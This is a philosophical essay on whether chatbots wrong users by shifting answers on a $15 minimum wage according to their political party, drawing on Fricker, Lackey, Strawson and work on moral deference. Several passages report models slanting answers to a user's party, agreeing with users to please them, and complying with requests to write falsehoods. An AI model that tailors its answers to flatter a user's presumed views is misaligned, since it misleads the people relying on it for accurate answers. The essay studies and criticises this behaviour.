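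The claim is hard to accept in full, because people predict each other's opinions all the time, often out of consideration. A host who avoids a subject because he expects it to be painful for a guest has not obviously wronged her. Basu's argument from history is more persuasive, but it does not easily apply to political parties. Race is a good clue at the club because the club kept black people out, whereas party is a good clue to opinions mainly because people join parties they agree with, or come to agree with the parties they join. The argument is stronger when a system infers politics from race, because a chatbot that assumes a black user is a Democrat and adjusts its answers is much more like the guest at the club.

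### The evidentialist reply

*Evidentialism* is the view that only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. Gardiner defends it by arguing that when a belief about someone based on demographic information is morally wrong, it also involves an ordinary error of reasoning. The woman at the Cosmos Club overlooked that the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. He was also 80, which is very old for an attendant. She relied on his race because it stood out to her, although his clothes and age were better evidence.

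Basu's version of the story removes the uniforms, but Gardiner also argues that the guest at the club should conclude only that the man is probably staff, and should be ready to give up even that. Gardiner was writing her essay in a coffee shop when two young men asked how her homework was going. She thinks their guess was reasonable and did not wrong her. But they asked several rounds of questions before they believed she was writing a book chapter, and she thinks they may have treated her poorly by being so reluctant. By this standard, a chatbot would be at fault if it kept treating a Republican as an opponent of the minimum wage after she had said she supported it, even if its first guess was fine.

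Gardiner also thinks that the moral character of a belief depends on the outlook it belongs to. A system might explain a conservative's probable opposition by her concern for jobs in low-wage counties, or by indifference toward the poor. The prediction would be the same, but the second explanation insults her, and the 80 percent figure doesn't support it.

Gardiner's objections to moral encroachment are mostly about consistency. Suppose a waiter has good evidence that white diners tip more than black diners on average. If only disparaging beliefs need extra evidence, he could be justified in expecting white diners to tip above the average while expecting nobody to tip below it. A chatbot would have the same problem if its designers let it predict the opinions of one party's members freely but required much stronger evidence for the other's. Gardiner also points out that brown-eyed people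 are overrepresented in prisons, so a guess that someone has brown eyes is more likely to be right about a prisoner than about anyone else. But because prison is a morally sensitive subject, encroachment could make the guess about the prisoner unjustified while allowing the same guess about other people, for whom the evidence is weaker.

Defenders of encroachment could try to specify the stakes more carefully, but Gardiner's reply already accounts for most real cases. The remaining case is one where the system has no information about a user except her party, and only estimates the probability that she holds a view, an estimate it will readily revise. Gardiner would see nothing wrong with that estimate, and this seems right for an opinion about the minimum wage.

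### Treating the user as an individual

Franklin could also complain that the woman failed to treat him as an individual. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. Wrongdoing by some members of a group does not justify imposing extra burdens on the others. The right can't simply be a demand for personalized treatment, because a risk score that uses hundreds of facts about a defendant is highly personalized and still predicts his conduct from that of other people.

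She allows the criminal law to use a fact about someone as a predictor on three conditions. The person must be able to control that fact. They must also be able to know that officials use it, and roughly how. Finally, any extra burdens they cannot avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the people who bear those burdens, so benefits to everyone else are not enough.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means respecting her autonomy. This requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and not judging her choices in a way that disparages her capacity to make them. He objects to statistics only when they displace this evidence about her own life.

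On both accounts, inferences from party are easier to justify than inferences from race or sex, because people choose a party. On Eidelson's account, the user's party label counts as evidence of how she has shaped her life. But her remarks about Seattle and the diner are better evidence of what she thinks about this question, and a system that gave more weight to her party would fail his test. On Jorgensen's account, the user can avoid the effects of the label by not mentioning it, but that is a poor defense if she has to hide her politics to get the answer everyone else gets. Jorgensen's conditions are for criminal law, where the burdens are much heavier, though she thinks a similar moral claim may hold in informal dealings.

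The condition about burdens is the hardest to meet when a system adapts its answer to identity alone. The errors affect users who disagree with their group, and a better answer for the majority does not compensate them. Meeting the condition would require evidence that adapting to the label also leaves these users better off overall, perhaps through better answers on other questions where they agree with their group.

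A user who tells a chatbot which party she supports probably consents to some use of that information. She may want examples from small businesses, or to hear the conservative case. But consent covers only what a person understands she is agreeing to, and few users would expect one sentence about themselves to reverse the view the model gives on many questions, as it did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. If the chatbot infers her politics from her vocabulary or earlier conversations, she has not volunteered anything. Even informed consent would only remove her complaint about how the system treated her, and would not make the changed answer more likely to be right.

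### Suspending judgment

Ross agrees with evidentialists that moral considerations don't affect whether a belief is rational, but he rejects profiling. In his main example, you work at a diner where someone keeps stealing teaspoons. Security footage shows that members of one demographic group, Y, commit 90 percent of the thefts. One morning you serve a table of Ys and a table of Zs, and afterwards some spoons are missing. Ross thinks you should not accuse the Ys, or even form the view that they are more likely to have taken the spoons.

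He asks you to suspend judgment, which means deliberately leaving the question open, rather than to believe against the evidence. He argues that we can have moral reasons to do this. Suppose you are about to interview a job candidate called James Smith, and you half remember that a man of that name had a disreputable affair with a friend of yours. You could check your email, but you leave the matter until after the interview because you know the answer might make you unfair. You are deciding for a moral reason, and the standards of evidence stay the same.

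The two reasons to suspend judgment at the diner are the risk of unfair suspicion and social equality. Ross thinks that equals should form no view of one another's intelligence, virtues or vices until a person has done something to earn one. This also counts against flattering assumptions, such as that an Asian person is good at math. Accounts based on risk struggle to explain what is wrong with those. Initial assumptions also affect how we interpret what people do later. If you expect members of some group to drive badly, you will take one careless turn as confirmation, though you would have excused it in someone else.

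Opposing a $15 minimum wage is not a vice or a sign of low intelligence, so Ross's policy does not directly rule out guessing whether a user opposes one. He also allows profiling for other purposes, as when a doctor considers a patient's ancestry in looking for sickle cell disease. But party labels carry judgments about character. A system that assumed a conservative was selfish or a progressive was naive would violate Ross's policy. So would one that simplified its explanation because it assumed that members of a certain party were less intelligent. Even a neutral guess can affect how the system interprets later questions. If the user asks who would really pay for the increase, the system may treat the question as an objection from a Republican and as curiosity from a Democrat.

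Repetition makes profiling worse. Ross quotes Andreas Mogensen, who borrows an image from the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye in which a single wire hardly restricts a bird, but many wires together make a cage. When people profile each other, each adds a wire or two, while one widely used chatbot can add a great many. If a million conservative Republicans asked it about the minimum wage, and it assumed they all opposed an increase when 20 percent supported one, it would misjudge 200,000 people in the same way. A user who often disagrees with her party would meet the same mistake on one topic after another, and asking again would not help.

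Still, many small annoyances do not necessarily amount to oppression. In Frye's image of the cage, the wires together limit what people can do with their lives, and a slanted answer about wages does not do that to Republicans. But the number of mistakes does change the designers' responsibility, because they choose one policy for every conversation and cannot excuse it by saying that each mistake is trivial.

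### Whether a model can wrong someone by believing

Doxastic wronging requires a believer, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) argue that AI systems can have them. On their view, a state is a belief because of what it does, such as disposing a system to reason and act as if some claim were true. They think predictions about individuals are among the clearest examples in current AI. If critics object that belief requires more agency than these systems have, Ma and Valton are willing to use the term "belief-like states" instead, and they expect the change to make little difference.

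Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose prior offenses included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score would have wronged Borden if nobody had seen or used it. One finds it intuitive that it would, and the other does not.

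Basu and Schroeder's argument for doxastic wronging also relies on intuition. They point out that people seem to owe an apology for a prejudiced belief even if they never express it, and that people owe apologies only to those they have wronged. This argument is weaker for a machine. A model can write an apology, but it is doubtful that a model can owe one, since owing an apology seems to require being responsible for what one thinks. So even if chatbots have states that function like beliefs, more argument is needed to show that the states themselves wrong anybody.

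It is also unclear whether a language model has a belief about the user when its answer shifts. On Ma and Valton's account, a prediction of the user's opinion would look like a belief if it guided the answer, but Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did not establish that any such prediction did.

If models have no beliefs, the action view is unaffected, because the model's replies still affect the user. Jorgensen's conditions also still apply, since they concern how a procedure distributes burdens. Moderate moral encroachment could no longer be used to judge whether the model's beliefs are justified, but the same moral stakes would still determine how likely it must be that a user holds an opinion before a chatbot writes as though they do. Gardiner's criticisms would apply to replies that ignore better evidence or claim too much certainty.

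Part of Ross's proposal still applies to a model without attitudes. Designers could adopt his default policy and build a system that does not judge users' intelligence or character by their group. But his deeper reason was that citizens should regard one another as equals, and such a model does not regard anyone as an equal or an inferior. The argument would then have to rely on what people learn from the model's replies, or on what the designers' choices express about the users.

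If a model has no beliefs, it cannot wrong a user by what it believes about her (doxastic wronging). A prediction that never affected a reply would then wrong nobody, unless a person came to believe it, as a judge reading Borden's score might. The user would still have her main complaint, that the model gave her a different answer about the minimum wage because of her party.

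## Epistemic injustice when the user has not spoken

The user might also complain that the system failed to respect her as someone with knowledge and opinions of her own. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. Most of her examples involve people who speak and are not believed. A user who gives only her party has said nothing about the minimum wage that anyone could disbelieve, so it is not obvious that the idea applies to her.

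### Not believed, or not asked

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, begins with a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her missing fiancé. The fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He gives her less credibility than she deserves because she is a woman, which Fricker calls a *credibility deficit*. She defines the central case of *testimonial injustice* as a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Her most serious example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that he could not have beaten his accuser, but the white jury cannot bring itself to believe him.

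Fricker also describes a pre-emptive form of epistemic injustice that happens before anyone speaks. In a passage quoted in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee 2021), she writes that groups who suffer from such prejudice tend "simply not to be asked" for their opinions. Her lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* describes a real case in which the police insulted a witness and lost evidence. In 1993, white teenagers in London stabbed Stephen Lawrence to death in a racist attack. The chief witness was his friend Duwayne Brooks, who was also black. The official inquiry found that the only senior officer there before the ambulance came did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened. Nobody suggested taking Brooks along to search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been seen. When he did offer information, the officers failed to follow it up energetically.

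A chatbot that adapts to a conservative Republican without asking what she thinks passes over her as the police passed over Brooks, but the resemblance is limited. The police needed what Brooks knew, whereas a chatbot can explain the research on wages without the user's opinion, and it usually doesn't ask users who mention no party either. Not asking becomes a problem only when the system substitutes the group's usual opinion for hers. Even then, the reason is different, because the officers acted as though Brooks's word was worth little, while the system responds as though the user's opinion were already known.

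### Informants and sources of information

Fricker uses a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig to explain what is wrong with testimonial injustice. *Varieties of testimonial injustice* recounts how Craig imagines a simple community whose members have no concept of knowledge but need true beliefs about their surroundings. Nobody can see everything, so they rely on others who are better placed. An *informant* is a person who conveys information to an inquirer. A *source of information* is anything from which the inquirer can learn something. A guest who tells you it is raining is an informant. If she arrives bedraggled and shaking out her umbrella, you can tell it is raining before she speaks, and she is then a source. Fricker thinks testimonial injustice reduces an informant to a mere source, like a felled tree whose age we can tell from its rings.

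The user is an informant about her party, because the system takes her word for it. When the system makes the first inference, from her party to her predicted opinion, it treats her as a source. This isn't wrong in itself, just as it isn't wrong for a host to infer rain from a guest's wet umbrella. But if the guest explains that a neighbor's sprinkler soaked her, and the host still concludes from the umbrella that it is raining, he has set aside what she told him in favor of what he inferred from her appearance.

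*Prediscursive Epistemic Injury* (Lobb, 2018) describes a doctor who appears to treat his patient as an informant but doubts her as soon as she contradicts his paperwork. Asking users for their opinions would be just as pointless if the chatbot then gave more weight to their label than to their answers. Kimi-K2.5 may have done this to conservatives who argued for the left in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Those users had stated a view, however. If a user has given only a label, the system hasn't yet disregarded her opinion, and she can still correct its guess.

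### Too much credibility

An answer that suits the user's party seems to give the user too much credit. Fricker doubts that such a *credibility excess* is normally an injustice. Credibility is not scarce like wealth, so a hearer doesn't have to work out how to share it fairly, only match it to the evidence. Excess can still burden people without insulting them as knowers. Patients may trust a family doctor on questions that need a specialist, or a junior colleague may admire a professor too much to find the mistakes in the professor's draft.

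Fricker allows one exception, a member of a ruling elite who grows up among people who constantly overrate him, until he is dogmatic and impervious to criticism. She thinks he has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, but only cumulatively, because no single instance wrongs him enough to count as one. This example fits chatbots better than her main ones do. One slanted answer about wages does a user little harm, but years of agreement from an assistant consulted every day might make the user as closed-minded as the man in the example. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the experiments described so far followed users for two weeks at most.

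In 2011 the philosopher José Medina objected that credibility is comparative, so an excess for one person can put another at a disadvantage. When jurors trust Robinson's white accusers too readily, for example, his word counts for less. Yap (2017), in *Credibility Excess and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, similarly argues that we should consider the excess credibility many perpetrators receive as well as the deficit many victims suffer.

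Lackey (2017), in *Norms of Credibility*, describes a hearer who has equally good evidence for trusting two people, but believes her white friend and dismisses a black stranger because he is black. Lackey argues that believing the friend for no good reason adds to the unfairness, just as it is unfair to deprive one daughter of food at random and more unfair to then feed the other. This argument is persuasive when two people compete to be believed, as in a trial. But it gives little support to a complaint about separate chatbot conversations, because a model that agrees too readily with a Republican doesn't thereby disbelieve a Democrat who later asks the same question.

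Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that inflated credibility can wrong the person who receives it, including through typecasting and compulsory representation. In one of her examples, summarized in the Center for the Humanities profile *Emmalon Davis*, people at predominantly white institutions often assume that students and faculty of color are experts on everything to do with their racial or ethnic difference, and push them into research, teaching and service on those subjects, where their work is easy to exploit. A black chemistry student whose classmates keep asking her for "the black view" of policing gets plenty of credibility, but as a representative of black people and not for anything she has studied or thought.

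The dispute remains open. In *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice*, Dyck (2025) rejects Fricker's view that overrating male students in a classroom involves no epistemic injustice. If Davis and Dyck are right, a chatbot may still commit an epistemic injustice when it agrees with the user.

### How the label-only case compares

A system that makes both inferences attributes to the user an opinion typical of her group and treats it as a reason to change its answer, regardless of what she actually thinks.

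Davis's students have to speak for their group, whereas here the model uses the user's group to predict her views. In both cases, group membership takes the place of the person's own judgment. Typecasting is therefore a reasonable description of what happens to the user, but compulsory representation and exploitation are not, because nobody makes her speak or uses her work.

As with any prediction from a group frequency, the errors fall on members who disagree with the majority. If a Republican supports the increase, the system attributes to her an opinion she rejects and moves its answer away from her own view. It would have predicted her opinion more accurately if she had never mentioned her party. Asking her would also give the system more information than asking a member of the majority, whose opinion it could have guessed from the party alone.

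A dissenter who notices this might stop mentioning her party. Lee uses the term *anticipatory epistemic injustice* for the wrong people suffer when they withhold or change their testimony because they expect difficulties in giving it. One of her cases is religious people who don't report their experiences for fear that nobody will take them seriously. The dissenting Republican's case is only weakly comparable, because she loses much less by omitting her party than they do by concealing a religious experience, and most users would not know that the label had affected the answer.

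*Don't Put Words in My Mouth* (2020) describes a closer fit, *self-appointed speaking-for*, which means speaking on behalf of a person or group without their authorization, as when someone answers a question put to another person. The paper presents this as a testimonial injustice that doesn't require prejudice. A chatbot that writes "as a conservative, you will worry about small businesses" speaks for the user in this sense. If it only moves its answer to the right, it attributes no words to her. The explicit attribution is easier to object to, and also easier for her to correct.

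### Agreement that gives her no credit

The obvious objection is that the chatbot agrees with the user. Robinson's jury disbelieved him and the police neglected Brooks, but the chatbot gives the Republican an answer she will probably like, and she can keep talking as long as she wishes. Calling this silencing seems to stretch the word to cover any mistaken guess.

One reply is that agreeing with a view the user never stated gives her no credit as a thinker. If a stranger assumes from your hat that you oppose the minimum wage and tells you how right you are, he hasn't complimented your reasoning. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that a person's standing as a knower can fall even when she gains in other respects. They describe benevolent condescension, in which someone helps or explains because he wrongly assumes that the other person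 can't manage alone. A chatbot would be condescending in this way if it gave a Republican only the conservative case because it assumed that she couldn't follow both sides.

It also doesn't matter much whether the user notices. Lackey imagines that scientists ignore a paper because its author is a woman. The author never finds out, and reading the paper would have changed nothing for her or the field. Lackey thinks the scientists have still denied her the intellectual respect they owe her. So a user's satisfaction with an answer can't prove that the system has treated the user properly.

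But these replies show only that agreement may be disrespectful, not that the user suffers a credibility deficit. Symons and Alvarado's condescending helper has a low opinion of someone's abilities, whereas predicting that a Republican opposes a minimum wage implies nothing about how well she reasons. Lackey's scientist has written a paper for others to evaluate, while the user hasn't offered a view. In a note, Lackey distinguishes two readings of the rule that hearers should match credibility to evidence. On the first, a hearer who judges a speaker's credibility must follow the evidence. The second also requires the hearer to make that judgment. On the second reading, readers who never open the scientist's paper would violate the rule, but it still applies only when someone has said something.

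The objection therefore defeats the claim that the chatbot has silenced the user. She has a better complaint as the person who receives the answer. In Craig's community, she would be the inquirer who wants to know about the minimum wage, and the chatbot would be her informant. She needs its answer to depend on the facts, because an answer that depends on her party is a poor guide to the policy even when it happens to be right. This complaint doesn't require her to disagree with her group, so a typical Republican has it too.

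### Accurate generalizations without prejudice

Fricker's account gives the chatbot a further defense, because epistemic injustice, as she describes it, requires prejudice. She accepts that hearers who don't know a speaker have to use stereotypes, meaning widely held associations between a group and some attribute. This can be entirely proper if the stereotype is reliable. A prejudice is a judgment that someone forms or keeps without proper regard for the evidence.

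In Fricker's example of an innocent error, an ethicist looks up an academic online and takes him for a doctor because his name is listed under medical sciences. When he criticizes a theory in moral philosophy, she gives him less credibility than she would give a colleague. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker sees no testimonial injustice in this, and she thinks there would be none even if a hopelessly careless search had caused the mistake. On this account, a system that uses an accurate survey to predict a Republican's opinion, and gets it wrong, has made an innocent error at most. A bad survey would be worse evidence for designers to use, but relying on one wouldn't by itself make the system's mistakes unjust.

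People can also be prejudiced against a party, and philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. Lackey discusses a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, in which a woman called Zara finds a news article whose writer calls himself a "committed tea-partier", a supporter of an American conservative protest movement. Zara knows little about the movement but can't take it seriously, so she deletes the article. Maitra thinks that Zara may harm herself by missing something but does the writer no injustice. Perhaps hearers owe speakers a fair judgment only in special relationships, such as a juror's to a defendant, or when the speaker has a lot at stake.

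Lackey objects that Maitra's reasoning would also excuse dismissing a stranger because he is black. If a woman on the subway says that someone has raped her, and a passenger disbelieves her out of sexism, he wrongs her although they have never met. A rule based on stakes does no better, since a hearer often can't tell what is at stake, and a speaker who doesn't care what anyone thinks of her can still be a victim of racism. These examples make a strong case against Maitra's restrictions. They suggest that a chatbot would wrong a Republican if it gave less weight to the arguments she gives because of her party, even in a trivial conversation, but not that an accurate prediction of her opinion is prejudiced.

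Lackey, however, argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) that matching credibility to the available evidence is not always enough, because it allows two kinds of injustice, which she calls distributive and normative. Normative injustice concerns evidence that a hearer should have had but didn't. This idea is the most useful one for a critic of the chatbot, because asking the user would often have given better evidence of her opinion than her party does. But the chatbot should have had that evidence only if it needed to know her opinion, which it doesn't if it explains the research without guessing her view.

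One could drop the requirement of prejudice and say that people suffer an epistemic injustice whenever something interferes with their ability to share knowledge. That would explain why speaking for someone can be wrong even when the speaker means well. But a guess that the user can correct in one line interferes very little. A guess is more plausibly an injustice when the system hides it or keeps it after the user has corrected it.

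### What is documented about AI systems

Research on AI and epistemic injustice combines observed harms with arguments about how to classify them. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of epistemic injustice. Models can repeat prejudiced accounts from their training data, and people can use models to fabricate such accounts. Models can also misrepresent experiences they lack the cultural understanding to interpret, and they can give people unequal access to information because of who they are.

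For the first kind, Kay and colleagues cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 known falsehoods, and the model complied with 80 of the requests. In March, GPT-4 complied with all 100. One falsehood was that families bereaved by a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were hired actors. The tests show that the models complied, but both models are now long out of date. The damage to the families' credibility is an inference, because the tests only simulated misinformation, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge.

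The fourth kind, which they call *access injustice*, is closest to the identity-only shift. In one study they cite, researchers asked GPT-3.5 about the same airstrikes in different languages. The average death toll it gave was lower in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and higher in Arabic than in Hebrew for Israeli strikes. A death toll has one correct value, so at least some of these users received false information. That is easier to show here than for an answer about the minimum wage. But the differences might come from the training texts in each language rather than from any inference about the person asking.

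Other evidence involves real people. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke. They also report the case, examined by Symons and Alvarado, of a prisoner wrongly denied parole because of his score from COMPAS, the program that scored Brisha Borden. He gave his supervisors evidence in his favor but remained in prison. His case is much closer to Fricker's central examples than the label-only case, because he spoke and officials gave the score more weight than what he said.

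In the political experiments from 2026, answers changed with the user's party, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals. Whether this is an epistemic injustice depends on the theory. Kay and colleagues are mainly concerned with marginalized groups, and supporters of a major American party are not generally marginalized. Symons and Alvarado extend the idea to anyone, including university faculty, who is subordinate to those who use the technology. A user who can't see how a chatbot adapts to her is in a weaker position than its developer. But Symons and Alvarado's definition also requires that her standing as a knower falls *because* of her position, which the experiments don't show.

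Kay and colleagues also expect unequal access to create echo chambers and isolate groups from one another. This could happen if Republicans and Democrats received different accounts of the same research on wages. The experiments with political labels could not detect these effects because their users were only descriptions in prompts. A better test would give real Republicans who support a $15 minimum wage either an adapted or an unadapted answer, then compare what they learned and whether they felt the chatbot had listened to them.

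## Why a user's own reasons count differently

A user who tells a chatbot only her party makes no claim about the minimum wage. If she gives only her opinion, she claims just that she thinks the answer is no. If she also gives her reasons, about local pay, rents and the diner where she works, the chatbot can examine them.

### What a reason adds

A model can check the parts of her remark separately. Published figures would show whether pay and rents in her county are half those in Seattle. Her claim that a minimum wage does more harm where pay is lower is a general one about employers, which economists can study. Her forecast about the diner depends on what she has seen at work, so the model mostly has to take her word for it. Each part has the same bearing on the minimum wage whoever offers it, so the remark would be just as good an argument if it came from a progressive Democrat in the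 same county.

The remark also shows her objection, which applies to a single national minimum wage but not to a lower minimum for cheaper counties. A model could point this out, or add that a $15 minimum would raise more people's pay in a county where most workers earn less than that. The model couldn't tell from her party, or from a bare "no", that these were the points to discuss with her.

A model should change its answer in response to a user's reason only if the reason contains information the model lacked or shows that its first answer missed something. Otherwise, the model should discuss the reason and keep its answer. The argument about regional prices is familiar, and a model that has already taken it into account gets no new information from reading it again. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the users' reasons added no facts to the news item, so large shifts toward those users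 would be hard to justify.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

An opinion given without reasons offers nothing to check, so its value depends on the person who holds it. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) distinguishes two ways of giving someone a reason to believe a claim, which are changing the evidence they have and inviting them to trust you. The user's remarks about rents mostly work in the first way, while an opinion without reasons can work only in the second. Her party label does neither for claims about the minimum wage, because she has not asked anyone to believe anything about it.

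In Hinchman's main example, a man obviously needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he gives her word no weight, he slights her. He would not necessarily slight her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, because she would not have been inviting his trust. He also would not slight her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he would distrust the watch, not her. By telling him the time, she also takes on a responsibility. If someone challenges him, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, he can criticize her for misleading him.

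Richard Moran defends a similar view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. He holds that when a speaker tells you something, he explicitly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If you watch a friend walk to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells you there is beer in the fridge, you also have a right to complain if there is none. Philosophers call Moran's position the *assurance view* of testimony.

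Nobody takes responsibility for a predicted opinion. If a system predicts that the user opposes the increase when she supports it, she has not misled anyone. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, makes a related distinction between predicting what a person will do and expecting something *of* her. She can let you down only if you expect something of her.

A user who says "I think the answer is no" clearly vouches that this is her opinion, but it is less clear that she vouches for the claim that a $15 minimum wage is bad policy. "I think" is often a hedge, and Graham remarks that people can make hedged assertions but cannot give hedged assurances. She does not hedge her statement that local rents are half those in Seattle, and the chatbot can reasonably ask where she got the figure.

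Graham adds that you can believe what someone said without believing the speaker. If a man tells you that he is Scottish, and his strong Scottish accent is what convinces you, you have not believed *him*. Similarly, a system that infers a Republican's opposition to the increase from her party isn't relying on her word, even if she has just said that she opposes it.

The assurance view has serious problems as a general theory of how we learn from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an objection by Jennifer Lackey in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and a woman called Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is equally good at judging what people say. Your friend has assured only you, but it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. The encyclopedia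 adds that Hinchman's account requires hearers to recognize complicated intentions in the speaker. Children cannot do this until they are about five or six, yet they learn from their parents much earlier.

Graham thinks that an assurance may just be a distinctive kind of evidence. People who expose themselves to complaint usually have grounds for what they say, and anyone who hears them can take that as evidence. He compares this to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce but any driver can use to predict how fast others will go. This reading suits chatbots better, because it is doubtful that a chatbot can be slighted or have a right to complain. It also still distinguishes an assurance from a group label, because a user who has made no claim about the minimum wage has not exposed herself to complaint about it.

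David Hume's account of testimony poses a harder challenge. Hume held that we believe people because experience has shown that human reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* presents this as an inference: she, or people like her, have generally been reliable about such things, so she is probably reliable now and what she says is probably true. If "people like her" means a group, even taking her word depends on a group statistic.

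But that statistic, like a witness's error rate, only indicates how far to trust a statement, and a user who gives only her party has said nothing about the minimum wage. Reliability also varies by subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that your friends are probably very good at reporting what music they like, but some are likely to be much less reliable about politics. A user's word is therefore excellent evidence of her view on the minimum wage, though much weaker evidence that the view is correct.

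### Reasoning with someone and managing her

The difference between answering a user's argument and fitting a reply to her probable opinion resembles a distinction in the philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture on blame and free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson contrasted the attitudes of people involved in ordinary relationships, such as gratitude and resentment, with the *objective attitude*, which means seeing someone as a person to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". He wrote that you can negotiate with someone you see this way, but you cannot reason with her, and can at most pretend to.

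We tend to take this attitude toward very young children and people with severe mental disturbances. But Strawson thought we could also take it toward ordinary adults for a while, to escape the strains of involvement, to help us decide on a policy, or out of curiosity. He did not condemn this. A company that studies its users' likely objections takes this attitude to help it set policy.

The attitude is out of place when a user asks what the correct answer is. A model that shifts its answer rightward because the user is a Republican treats her opinion as a fact about her to accommodate, without assessing whether the opinion is correct. If the model replied to her argument about rents instead, the reply might be an unwelcome correction, but she could answer it and show that the model was mistaken.

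A model can also manage a user after she has stated an opinion, or even after she has given reasons that it could discuss with her. For example, it might praise her point about Seattle and adopt her conclusion only because people like agreement.

Strawson was writing about people, and most of what he called participant attitudes are feelings that a chatbot may not have. He observed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help me or acting out of contempt, but I will resent it much more in the second case. A user who discovers that a chatbot has been managing her may have nobody to resent except its designers. But the contrast between reasoning with her and managing her still applies to how the reply depends on what she says. A better argument would have changed the reply of someone who was reasoning with her, but it makes no difference to a system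 that responds only to her label.

### Moral views on someone else's word

People who agree on how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate and how many people would earn more could still disagree about whether the gain was worth the loss. That question is moral, and many philosophers doubt that anyone should settle a moral question by taking another person's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who tells you that a taco truck is open. Her word is plainly enough to justify you in believing that, but it is much less clear that it could justify you in believing that eating the truck's grilled beef is wrong.

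Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, describes a debate between pessimists and optimists about *moral deference*, which means believing a moral claim only because someone else has said it. Alison Hills, the best-known pessimist, argued in 2009 that normal adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony or defer to moral experts, although she allowed that there were probably exceptions. The most familiar explanation is that people who defer don't understand why the claim is true, and that this detracts from their virtue or from the moral worth of what they do.

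Sarah McGrath, whom Knutzen also counts among the pessimists, presented moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have objective answers. If there are moral facts as there are medical facts, it is strange that we welcome expertise in medicine but are suspicious of it in morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, by Davia and Palmira, proposes that the suspicion is about deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. On this view, to defer to a user on a moral question, a chatbot would need some reason, other than her being the one in the conversation, to think that she was better placed to judge than all the people who disagree with her.

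David Enoch, one of the three philosophers behind the sensitivity account of legal evidence, is the leading optimist about moral deference. In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), he argues that we have a duty to minimize the risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is more likely to be right, this duty can require us to follow her judgment, just as it can require us to check a fact before acting on it. He still finds moral deference fishy, because we want people to respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as the pain it causes, and not merely to the information that it is wrong. He thinks the same unease applies to any opaque moral evidence, meaning evidence that indicates a verdict without showing what makes it correct.

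Knutzen takes a position between the two, holding that there is a standing presumption against moral deference but that stronger reasons can outweigh it. It is also usually worse to keep a moral belief on someone's word than to acquire it that way. In an example from Bernard Williams, a student accepts his professor's moral conclusion without following the reasoning. Little has gone wrong if he later thinks it through and sees the point, but something has if he still believes it years later only because the professor said so. Nobody would object to his holding a belief about arctic foxes that way. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* similarly holds that deferring may almost always be the right choice when finding out for oneself is too burdensome, even if knowing without deferring would have been better.

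For one sincere user and one question, a predicted moral opinion is an even weaker ground for changing one's mind than a stated one, which is already doubtful. A predicted opinion can be mistaken about the policy in every way that a stated one can, and the user may not hold it at all. The model also cannot find out her reasons for an opinion it has only predicted, whereas Williams's student could go back to his professor's reasoning.

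However, the conclusion doesn't hold as a general rule. Suppose you know a wise friend so well that you are sure she would condemn breaking a certain promise, but you can't reach her. Her predicted verdict might be a better guide than a stranger's stated one, and by Enoch's argument you should then follow it. The prediction is valuable because you know she has good judgment. A chatbot learns nothing comparable about a user from a party label.

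Hills's kind of pessimism doesn't support the conclusion either. If deference is a problem because the person who defers lacks understanding, it is equally a problem whether she defers to an opinion someone has stated or to one she has predicted. A chatbot may also have no virtue to lose. The pessimists' worry applies more naturally to the user, who may accept the chatbot's moral answer on its word. If the chatbot took that answer from the usual view of the user's party, she is deferring to her party without knowing it.

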